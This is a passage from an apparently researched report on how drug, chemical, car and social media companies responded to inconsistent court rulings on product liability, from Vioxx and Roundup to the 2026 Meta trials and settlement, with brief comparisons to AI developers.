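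Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying the result widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots get plenty of safety information. A parent whose child uses a chatbot has far less control than a pilot. By design, the study also leaves out how makers respond to liability. The Act barely changed their incentive to design new planes safely, because it left them fully liable for a plane's first 18 years, and at a 5% interest rate a dollar of liability 18 years away is worth only about 42 cents today.

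Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, when makers were leaving, and they blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards home-built planes, which crash more often. The size of the effect depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, and blaming it for the full 90% seems too much given the other troubles of the period. Still, it is plausible that people keep using an old product when liability drives a safer new one off the market.

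### Liability costs and research

Aircraft were an extreme case. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared liability costs with research spending across American manufacturing. When liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs were associated with more research spending and more new products. When they were very high, the relationship reversed. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were worried about design-defect claims.

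A firm might spend research money on designing products to avoid lawsuits without making them any less dangerous. Viscusi and Moore also measured the cost of liability, not how much it varied between courts. An unpredictable system could leave a firm on either side of the turning point, though small-plane makers in the 1980s were probably well beyond it.

### Which response dominated

Carmakers mostly relied on litigation. They argued preemption over airbags and seat belts for two decades, and Tesla has fought, appealed, lobbied and settled while selling the same software in every state. Carmakers made their cars safer mostly when regulators required it or buyers wanted it. This is unsurprising given the sums involved. Tesla takes in roughly $260 million a day, so the largest Autopilot verdict so far would cost it less than one day's revenue, and seven years after the crash it may still not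 have to pay. Only small-plane makers, whose liability was large relative to their sales, responded mainly by withdrawing, and they cut production nationwide instead of leaving particular states.

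## What did drug and chemical makers do when courts disagreed?

Like carmakers, drug and chemical makers fought in court, but they also took several products off the market. It is harder to prove what caused the harm in their cases than in carmakers' cases, because heart attacks and cancers are common among people who never used the product. A jury must decide whether the plaintiff would have fallen ill anyway, and juries that see much the same evidence about the company can easily disagree, as they did over the painkiller Vioxx.

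### Seventeen Vioxx verdicts

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. According to The New York Sun's *Key Events in the Saga of Vioxx*, in June 2000 Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of a study called VIGOR, in which patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the Vioxx label did not mention the heart attack finding until April 2002. On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug, which was earning $2.5 billion a year, after another study showed that Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in people who took it for more than 18 months.

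In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253.4 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died after eight months on Vioxx. In November a New Jersey jury cleared Merck of liability for the heart attack of Frederick Humeston, who had taken the drug for two months. By October 2007 juries had reached 17 verdicts, 12 of them for Merck. Merck's *Form 10-K* for 2007 lists all the verdicts.

| Court | Verdicts for Merck | Verdicts for plaintiffs | What happened to the plaintiffs' awards |
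|---|---|---|---|
| Texas state courts | 0 | 2 | $253.4m cut to $26.1m, then to nothing; $32m cut to about $7.75m, then to nothing |
| New Jersey state courts | 4 | 2 | $13.5m cut to $4.5m; $47.5m still under challenge when Merck settled |
| Federal courts | 4 | 1 | $51m cut to $1.6m |
| California state courts | 1 | 0 | None (another jury deadlocked) |
| Alabama, Florida and Illinois state courts | 3 | 0 | None |

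Judges set aside two of Merck's 12 wins, including the one against Humeston. New evidence had emerged that, according to *The Vioxx Litigation* (McClellan, 2008), showed a published study had left out information about the drug's risks. A second jury heard that evidence in 2007 and awarded Humeston and his wife $47.5 million.

A jurisdiction's reputation was a poor predictor of its jury verdicts. A jury in Madison County, Illinois, cleared Merck, although business groups regarded the county as one of the worst places in the country to be a defendant. Texas juries found against the company both times, but state law and judges then eliminated the awards. The state's cap on punitive damages removed most of the money. An appeals court threw out the rest of the Ernst award in May 2008 for lack of evidence that Vioxx had caused the death, and the state's Supreme Court ended the other case on similar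 grounds in 2011, according to a statement by Merck (2011).

Some of the split reflects differences between patients. In April 2006 one New Jersey jury heard two cases together and decided that Vioxx had contributed to John McDarby's heart attack but not to Thomas Cona's. KFF Health News' *Appeals Courts Overturn Two Verdicts, Judgment on Award Payment in Vioxx Lawsuits* reports that McDarby had taken the drug for four years and Cona for 22 months. But length of use does not explain all the verdicts. Elaine Doherty took Vioxx for nearly three years and lost. Leonel Garza had had heart disease for 23 years and took Vioxx for less than a month, and his family won $32 million in Texas.

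### How the verdicts set a price

Merck had promised to try every case, and for three years it settled none. On 9 November 2007 it agreed to pay a fixed $4.85 billion to end the claims that Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. It had already spent $1.2 billion on legal costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007).

About 47,000 people or families had claims, so the deal came to roughly $103,000 each, though many did not qualify, which left more for the others. The verdicts seem to imply a much higher price. By the time of the settlement, judges had reduced the five awards to a total of about $96 million, an average of $5.7 million across the 17 verdicts. At that average, 47,000 claims would have cost nearly $270 billion.

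Nobody expected Merck to pay that, because almost none of the claims could reach a jury. Courts had produced 17 verdicts in 26 months, and at that pace the 26,500 pending lawsuits would have taken more than 3,000 years. Little of the award money survived, either. Excluding Humeston's award, the other 16 verdicts yielded only about $6 million, an average of about $380,000 each before either side's trial costs. By comparison, $103,000 looks like a discount for delay and legal fees.

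Merck's winning record probably lowered the price of its settlement too. Wyeth had lost the first five trials over its diet-drug combination fen-phen and set aside about $21.1 billion, as FDAnews reported after the early Vioxx trials. Analysts projected that Merck would pay $25 billion to $50 billion, though one of them called such forecasts "an exercise in futility". If the $25 billion figure was right, Merck's $1.2 billion of legal spending saved it around $20 billion, a much better return than the lawyers earned in the ten-state example. But that figure was a guess, and Merck might have settled for less than $25 billion even without the trials.

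Song (2025), in *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)*, treats the selection of bellwether trials as a sampling problem. The Vioxx sample was better than most in one respect, because Merck refused to settle individual cases and so could not settle the strongest ones and leave only the weak ones for juries.

Differences between states' deadlines for suing also affected when Merck settled. Parloff (2007), in *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement*, recalls asking Mark Lanier, Carol Ernst's lawyer, what Merck should do. Lanier said it should wait until most of the deadlines had passed and then settle everything, so that the offer would not attract new claims. Merck waited until, by its own calculation, the deadline had expired in 42 states. There were about 7,500 lawsuits at the time of the first verdict, according to KFF Health News' *Jury Finds Merck Liable for Death of Vioxx User*,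 and more than three times as many two years later.

Plaintiffs also had reason to fear that judges would end their cases before trial. In April 2007, a Texas judge overseeing about 1,000 Vioxx suits relied on a 2003 state law protecting drugs with FDA-approved labels to dismiss a warning claim. The US Supreme Court was considering whether federal law barred such claims nationwide, and a plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck's Vioxx tactic pays off* gave that as one reason to settle. The Court ruled in favor of patients sixteen months after the deal. By then, about 99.8% of eligible claimants had enrolled in the settlement, according to Merck's *Form 10-K* for 2008.

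McClellan considers the outcome a failure of deterrence, since a rich company can wear down plaintiffs' lawyers until they accept a fraction of what the claims are worth. This is partly right, as Merck resisted stronger warnings while the drug was on sale and the prospect of lawsuits did not make it warn doctors promptly. But Merck paid about $6 billion in settlement and legal costs, more than two years of Vioxx sales, and it withdrew the drug eleven months before the first jury verdict. The withdrawal then set off most of the lawsuits. McClellan cites the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar's argument that this discourages companies from acting on new safety data, because the public takes the action as a confession.

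### One molecule under two rules

The Supreme Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009, too late for the Vioxx plaintiffs. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable because the FDA had approved its label. The Court disagreed, six to three. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. A brand maker can use this defense only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

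A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, and its maker has to copy the brand's label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and developed tardive dyskinesia, a lasting loss of muscle control. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation* explains that the FDA moved this risk into a boxed warning, its strongest kind, only in 2009, after both women had fallen ill. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law preempted their claims, because the generic makers could not have changed the label on their own. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court extended this ruling to claims that a drug's design was defective. Karen Bartlett, who had lost most of her skin after taking a generic painkiller, lost her $21 million award as a result.

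A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist hands over the brand or the generic. States disagreed about whether someone injured by a generic could sue the brand's maker over the label that the generic copied. Alabama's Supreme Court allowed it in 2013, but the legislature overrode that ruling in 2015. California's Supreme Court allowed it in 2017. Most other courts have refused. Federal appeals courts also split over whether patients could sue generic makers that failed to copy an improved brand label. In 2013, the court covering Ohio allowed such a claim and the court covering Louisiana rejected one.

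In theory, brand makers should now watch for new risks more closely than generic makers do. AJMC's *FDA's Generic-Drug Label Rule Draws Controversy* (2014) describes liability as a strong incentive for brand makers to warn promptly. This difference matters most when the brand has left the market, because there may then be no company with both the power to change the label and a reason to do it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants generic makers to be liable, published testimony citing an industry figure that no brand version remained for 45% of generics sold. The group also counted 53 drugs that gained a boxed warning after generics had entered the market. That count shows that serious risks do emerge late, but not that any warning came later than it should have.

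There is little direct evidence of a difference. Jon Duke and colleagues at Indiana's Regenstrief Institute compared the side effects listed on labels for the same drug and reported in 2013 that more than two-thirds of drugs had discrepancies. Most were small, but for 9% of drugs the lists differed by more than ten side effects. This is consistent with generic makers being slow to update their labels, though the study did not compare labels before and after *Mensing*. Justin Bohn and colleagues (2015) examined reports of harm from five epilepsy drugs and found that brand makers had sent most of them, even when generics made up more than 90% of prescriptions. Liability may not explain this, because patients and doctors often know a drug by its brand name and report to that company. In 84% of the 2,500 reports that the team read closely, they could not tell whether the patient had taken the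 brand or a generic.

In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, which would have removed the basis for *Mensing*. Generic makers opposed the change, and the agency dropped it in 2018.

### Michigan's immunity

Michigan went further than the Supreme Court and protected brand makers too. A 1995 state law, which took effect in 1996, shielded drug makers from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and it carried its approved label. The main exception was for companies that had withheld information from the FDA or misrepresented it.

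Courts disagreed about that exception. In 2004 the federal appeals court for Michigan held that federal law mostly blocked it, so a patient could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. In 2006 the appeals court in New York allowed Michigan patients to use it against the maker of Rezulin, a diabetes drug. The US Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place. Michigan patients could therefore pursue Rezulin claims before a federal judge in New York, but probably not before one in Detroit. Suing in the manufacturer's home state did not always help. In 2007 New Jersey's Supreme Court applied Michigan's law to a Michigan man's claim against a New Jersey drug company and dismissed it.

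Michigan's attorney general sued Merck to recover what the state had spent on Vioxx through Medicaid, the public health scheme for people on low incomes, but a state appeals court held in 2011 that the immunity law covered that claim too.

No published study seems to have measured whether the immunity made drugs less safe, and a large effect would be surprising. Drug companies sell the same pills with the same label nationwide, and Michigan has about 3% of the country's population, so the law removed about 3% of a typical maker's expected liability. Supporters also hoped the law would keep the drug industry in the state. Pfizer announced in 2007 that it was closing its Ann Arbor research site, which employed about 2,100 people, though companies close laboratories for many reasons. Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023, and it is too early to see the effect.

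### Products that left the market

The morning-sickness drug Bendectin is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a product that was probably safe. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant American women took it. Parents of children with birth defects began suing its maker, Merrell Dow, in the late 1970s. In 1980 an FDA advisory panel found no demonstrated link between the drug and birth defects, and later studies supported that finding. Merrell stopped making the drug in 1983, saying that sales no longer justified its insurance and legal bills.

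Merrell later won nearly all of the litigation. A federal jury in Cincinnati rejected more than 800 claims at once in 1985, and appeal judges overturned most of the awards that other juries made. One of the cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), produced the federal rule on screening expert witnesses. If that rule had existed in 1980, the company might have kept selling the drug.

Jeffrey Kutcher and colleagues reported in 2003 that the rate of birth defects did not fall after Bendectin left the market, while the rate at which American hospitals admitted women for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy doubled. The trend is national, so other changes in medical care may have contributed to the rise in admissions. In 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. Canadian women had been able to buy it throughout.

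Vaccine makers nearly followed Merrell. In the early 1980s parents blamed the whooping-cough part of the DTP vaccine for brain damage in their children. They filed nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

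Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured families must first apply to a federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, but they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. They can reject the fund's decision and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot sue over a defect in the vaccine's design. Manufacturers stayed in the market, and in the 1990s they introduced a gentler whooping-cough vaccine, after the Act had removed most of their liability for the old one. Earlier lawsuits may have encouraged the research, but Japan had used a vaccine of this kind since 1981, and American health officials wanted one.

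The most careful measurement of companies leaving a market concerns suppliers rather than manufacturers. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants that contained Teflon, a DuPont plastic. The implants broke up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all of these suits but spent millions of dollars defending them, though it had earned only a few cents per implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers. In the early 1990s DuPont and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

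Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not fall noticeably, presumably because implants were a very small part of their market. Patents measure invention, not safety, so the result does not show that patients were worse off. It does show that a supplier can win its cases and still decide that selling to certain customers is not worthwhile. An AI developer that sells model access to makers of medical or companion apps is in a similar position and could drop those customers at little cost.

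Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that states which limited doctors' liability also saw fewer medical-device patents, with most of the decline among inventors in those states. Liability seems to have encouraged new devices when it fell on doctors and discouraged them when it fell on suppliers. This might be because doctors who risk being sued buy safer equipment, whereas suppliers can leave the market.

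### Roundup

Public agencies disagreed about whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer before juries did. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified its main ingredient, glyphosate, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. Users with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018.

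Monsanto lost the first three trials, all in California, with awards of $289 million, $80 million and about $2 billion. Judges reduced these to roughly $21 million, $25 million and $87 million. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay around $10 billion to resolve most of the claims then pending. From late 2021 Monsanto won nine trials in a row in several states. Then it started losing again, and in January 2024 a Philadelphia jury awarded one man $2.25 billion, which the judge cut to $400 million.

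Bayer announced its main change to the product in July 2021, after its early court losses and before its run of wins. From 2023 it would remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sold to American households, a step it said it was taking "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". Bayer said that most of the claims came from home gardeners. It would keep selling the old formula to farmers, who provided most of the revenue.

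That choice fits the theory closely, but it does not look like a gain in safety. If the EPA is right, the change prevented no cancers. If the juries were right, it protected gardeners but not farm workers, who generally use much more of the product. The replacement chemicals also have risks. Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, calculated in 2024 that the new household versions were on average 45 times more toxic to people over long-term exposure. The figure is rough, because the group opposes pesticides generally and toxicity scores do not measure how much reaches a gardener. But at least one of the substitutes, diquat, is clearly more poisonous than glyphosate if swallowed.

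Bayer kept arguing that federal law preempted claims over Roundup's lack of a cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia had agreed that this blocked the claims. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) lists two federal appeals courts, the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, and state courts in Oregon and California as having disagreed.

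The case that settled the matter was a small one. A St. Louis jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million in 2023, on his warning claim alone. Missouri's appeals court upheld the award and reasoned that Monsanto could have asked the EPA for a label change, as FindLaw explains. It did not appear that the company had ever done so. (The EPA had said in 2019 that it would not approve a cancer warning for glyphosate, which makes the request look rather pointless.)

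On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. It held that when the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning, a state cannot make the company pay for leaving one out (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of remaining suits, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

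*Durnell* and *Levine* can both be correct, because the statute on prescription drugs contains no clause like the one on pesticide labels. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning in *Durnell* to extend to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which do have similar clauses. *Durnell* does not cover every claim, because the Court held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that the pesticide statute allows claims that the product itself is defective. But juries can no longer give a manufacturer a reason to ask the EPA for a stronger warning, so the safety of the label now depends almost entirely on what the agency knows and decides.

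### Talc and the bankruptcy courts

Johnson & Johnson faced claims that talc in its baby powder contained asbestos and caused ovarian cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. Its trial results varied as much as Monsanto's. It won many trials, and appeals courts reversed some of its losses. In 2017 a Missouri court threw out a $72 million award because the woman had lived in Alabama and, under *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, Missouri had no power over her claim. But in 2018 a St. Louis jury awarded 22 women $4.69 billion. An appeals court cut that to about $2.1 billion, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay after the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2021.

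Four months later, Johnson & Johnson tried to take the talc claims away from juries altogether. It used a Texas law that lets a company split in two and choose which of the resulting companies takes on which debts. One of them, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and filed for bankruptcy two days later in North Carolina, where judges rarely dismiss a bankruptcy for bad faith. The filing froze around 38,000 claims, although Johnson & Johnson was worth more than $400 billion.

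A North Carolina judge transferred the case to New Jersey, where the company has its headquarters. In January 2023 the federal appeals court there ordered the case dismissed because LTL could draw on about $61.5 billion from its parent and so was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, a little over two hours after the dismissal took effect, this time offering $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed the second case in July. In September 2024 another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Houston and offered about $8 billion. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected that plan in March 2025, mainly because of irregularities in how lawyers collected claimants' votes and because the plan protected too many other companies from lawsuits.

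Like Merck's settlement, each of Johnson & Johnson's bankruptcy offers would have replaced unpredictable verdicts with one fixed sum. But a Vioxx claimant could refuse Merck's deal and go to trial, at least in theory, whereas a bankruptcy plan that won 75% of the votes could have bound everyone else. Although the bankruptcies failed, the first two filings helped Johnson & Johnson by stopping nearly all talc trials for most of 21 months.

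The bankruptcies dealt only with the cost of past sales and did not make the powder safer, because Johnson & Johnson had already stopped selling the talc version in the United States and Canada in May 2020. It blamed falling demand and misinformation, and it still maintains that the talc was safe. Ending those sales cost the company little, because the product made up about 0.5% of its American consumer health business and it had sold a cornstarch version for decades. It kept selling talc powder in other countries, where it faced far fewer lawsuits, until 2023. After the third bankruptcy failed, the company said it would fight the claims in court. In October 2025, a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family.

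## What did social media companies do when courts disagreed?

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost two trials within two days over harm to teenagers. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay the state $375 million, and a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a young woman $6 million. Five months later, Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' use of its apps across most of the United States and to pay state governments up to $18 billion.

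Social media companies resemble AI developers more than carmakers or drug makers do, because they can change their product overnight and offer a different version in each state. They have also faced a direct conflict between federal appeals courts over whether injured people can sue them at all.

### Recommendations and Section 230

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 still protects a service when its own algorithm picks which of other people's posts a user sees.

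Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, accidentally hanged herself in 2021 after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let her mother sue. The US Supreme Court had recently described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, so the Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's speech and not somebody else's. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

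The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered M.P.'s father and eight other people in a Charleston church in 2015. M.P. claimed that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by feeding him extreme posts. The court held that ranking and arranging posts is ordinary publishing, much like choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, so Section 230 barred her claims. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the conflict unresolved.

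Under these rulings, a recommendation that could cost a company millions of dollars in Philadelphia would cost it nothing in Baltimore. The gap is smaller in practice because Meta is a Delaware corporation. A family from Baltimore could sue it in Delaware's federal court, where judges must follow *Anderson*, though Meta would probably ask to move the case. Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have run a different algorithm in the Third Circuit's three states, and a separate algorithm would not have protected Meta from people in other states who sued in Delaware.

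*Anderson* also has limited value to plaintiffs, because a company whose recommendations count as its own speech loses Section 230 immunity but can invoke the First Amendment instead. Most plaintiffs have therefore sued over features rather than recommendations. They rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly contributed to a fatal crash. Snap had designed the filter, so the parents were not suing over other people's posts.

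Two judges in California then applied that idea differently to the same companies. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the state's coordinated cases in Los Angeles, let negligence claims proceed on the theory that features such as endless scrolling harm children regardless of what they watch. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal multidistrict litigation in Oakland, allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 blocked design claims over endless feeds and the lack of time limits or a night-time cut-off. A family's chance of recovering for a feature therefore depended partly on which judge had its case.

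### Two juries in two days

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In February and March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe considered whether the company had misled the public about the risks of its platforms, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram monthly as of March 2024.

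The Los Angeles verdict came the next day, 25 March, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, then 20, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and become addicted to both. TikTok had settled with her just before the trial, as the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted, and so had Snap. Judge Kuhl told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on Google's YouTube.

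Both juries found against Meta, so they did not really disagree. The amounts differ because the claims did. K.G.M. had to prove that the companies' carelessness was a substantial cause of her illness, whereas the state had to prove deception and could then seek a modest sum for each of tens of thousands of users. The states now suing OpenAI have brought the same kind of deception claim.

Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals only about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta fought the verdict anyway because thousands of similar claims were waiting. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury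 verdict*, 2026).

Meanwhile the companies avoided further juries. The first federal test case, brought by a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, was due for trial in June. Google, TikTok and Snap settled it in May, and Meta, the fourth defendant, settled later that month. Tech Oversight Project pointed out that the companies had chosen this case to go first. Meta had lost its first two trials, unlike Merck in the Vioxx litigation.

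### The threat to leave New Mexico

The New Mexico case had a second phase, without a jury, in which Judge Bryan Biedscheid would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and, if so, what the company must do to end it. The state asked for strict age verification, changes to the recommendation algorithm, an end to encrypted messaging and an outside monitor. In April, shortly before this phase began, Meta warned that it might withdraw its apps from the state. It argued that some demands were not feasible and that meeting others would require building separate apps for New Mexico. Torrez replied that Meta could make the changes and had altered its products before to keep access to a market.

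Meta's threat to withdraw from New Mexico was partly credible because the state is a small market. It has about 2.1 million people, or 0.6% of the US population, and would bring in only around $600 million a year even if Meta earned half of its revenue in the United States. Meta has also blocked news in Canada since 2023 rather than pay publishers there. But withdrawing would have saved Meta only the cost of complying in future, not the $375 million penalty or any order to pay for past harm. Other states were about to bring Meta to trial with similar demands, and leaving a large state such as California would be much harder.

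Judge Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He accepted Meta's comparison of the platforms to a polluting factory, which a court can order to clean up but should not close. He described the pollution as psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children, and said it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

The judge's finding on causation relied partly on a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. An expert for the state used it to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. The estimate covers all platforms, not just Meta's, and a single survey cannot easily show whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more social media. Meta's experts testified that the research does not establish causation. The judge thought their approach was too narrow,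 because he also had evidence from psychiatrists, experiments in which people cut back on social media, and Meta's internal documents. That is a reasonable way to decide a civil case, but another judge could have interpreted the same evidence differently.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had planned for 15 years of spending, but the judge allowed only five and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame. With the jury's penalties, Meta owed New Mexico $942 million.

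Meta did much better on safety measures. Judge Biedscheid held it liable partly by following *Anderson*, and he did not discuss *M.P.* But he refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithm, autoplay or infinite scroll, though he found that these features help make the apps very hard for many teenagers to put down. He thought such an order would probably conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. It would also have applied only to Meta, so teenagers could have moved to TikTok or YouTube, which more of them already used every day. Federal privacy law limited what he could order on age checks for younger children, because it restricts collecting their data even to determine their age. He largely adopted Meta's own proposals for addressing compulsive use.

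Meta does not appear to have carried out its threat. It is hard to tell whether the threat influenced the outcome. Judge Biedscheid did not mention it, and his legal reasons were enough by themselves. But he did say he had to avoid making the platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible", and a company has an obvious interest in persuading a judge that a strict order would do that.

Part of the judgment requires Meta to stop New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its AI chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with children. Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as intended. The judge answered that misuse by teenagers was "reasonably expected", especially since Meta had spent much of the trial describing how they evade its safety tools. Courts may give the same answer to other AI developers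 who blame users for breaking their terms of service.

### A settlement with nearly every state

In the federal trial, which began in Oakland in mid-August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of deceiving the public and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Meta settled on 26 August, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying and Mark Zuckerberg had not yet appeared. The deal also ended Tennessee's separate case in state court. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

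Reports of the size of Meta's settlement range from $12 billion to $18 billion, for two reasons. First, Texas made its own deal, worth more than $1 billion, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) separates from the main agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Second, only part of the money is certain, and the rest depends on what Meta's rivals do, according to Gioino's *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (2026).

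| | Main agreement | Meta's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $12.1 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Payable only if rivals join | $5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | $18 billion |

The first column uses figures from the District of Columbia's attorney general. Meta's figures apparently include Texas, and the two columns match fairly well if about 30% of the Texas money is also conditional. Small differences remain. Connecticut's attorney general put the guaranteed amount at $12.19 billion, and according to PPC Land (2026), the court papers allow up to $17.2 billion.

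The settlement restricts teenagers' use more tightly than the New Mexico judgment does.

| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Night | No push notifications, 10pm to 7am | No access, midnight to 6am | Longer block |
| School hours | No push notifications | No push notifications | No change |
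| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default | No change |
| Recommendations | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised | No change |
| Age checks | Suspected under-13s must prove their age or lose the account | System to separate children, teenagers and adults within a year | No change |
| Checking | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor | No change |

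The New Mexico measures apply only to accounts in that state and last five years, and any appeal pauses the five-year period if Meta posts a bond. They restrict contact with strangers more than the settlement does. Meta may not recommend a teenager's account to adults, and adults without an existing connection may not message teenagers. A person must also review reports of new child abuse images before Meta passes them on, because the police had been receiving many useless reports.

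The settlement's measures apply in the states that signed, and Texas secured similar terms. Most are due by late February 2027, six months after the judge's approval. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, teenagers will not have to show government ID, so the limits depend on how well Meta can estimate ages. In Texas a parent can lift the two-hour limit, and the ban on notifications in school hours does not cover direct messages, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

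### The condition about rivals

Meta will owe the conditional $5.3 billion only if its rivals accept equivalent restrictions and pay a combined matching sum. Meta's account mentions TikTok and YouTube, while OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) and Connecticut's attorney general also include Snap. Rivals can take on the restrictions by settling, by becoming subject to a law that imposes them, or by complying voluntarily under verification (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A new app could undo the condition if at least five million teenagers used it for at least half an hour a day over four months.

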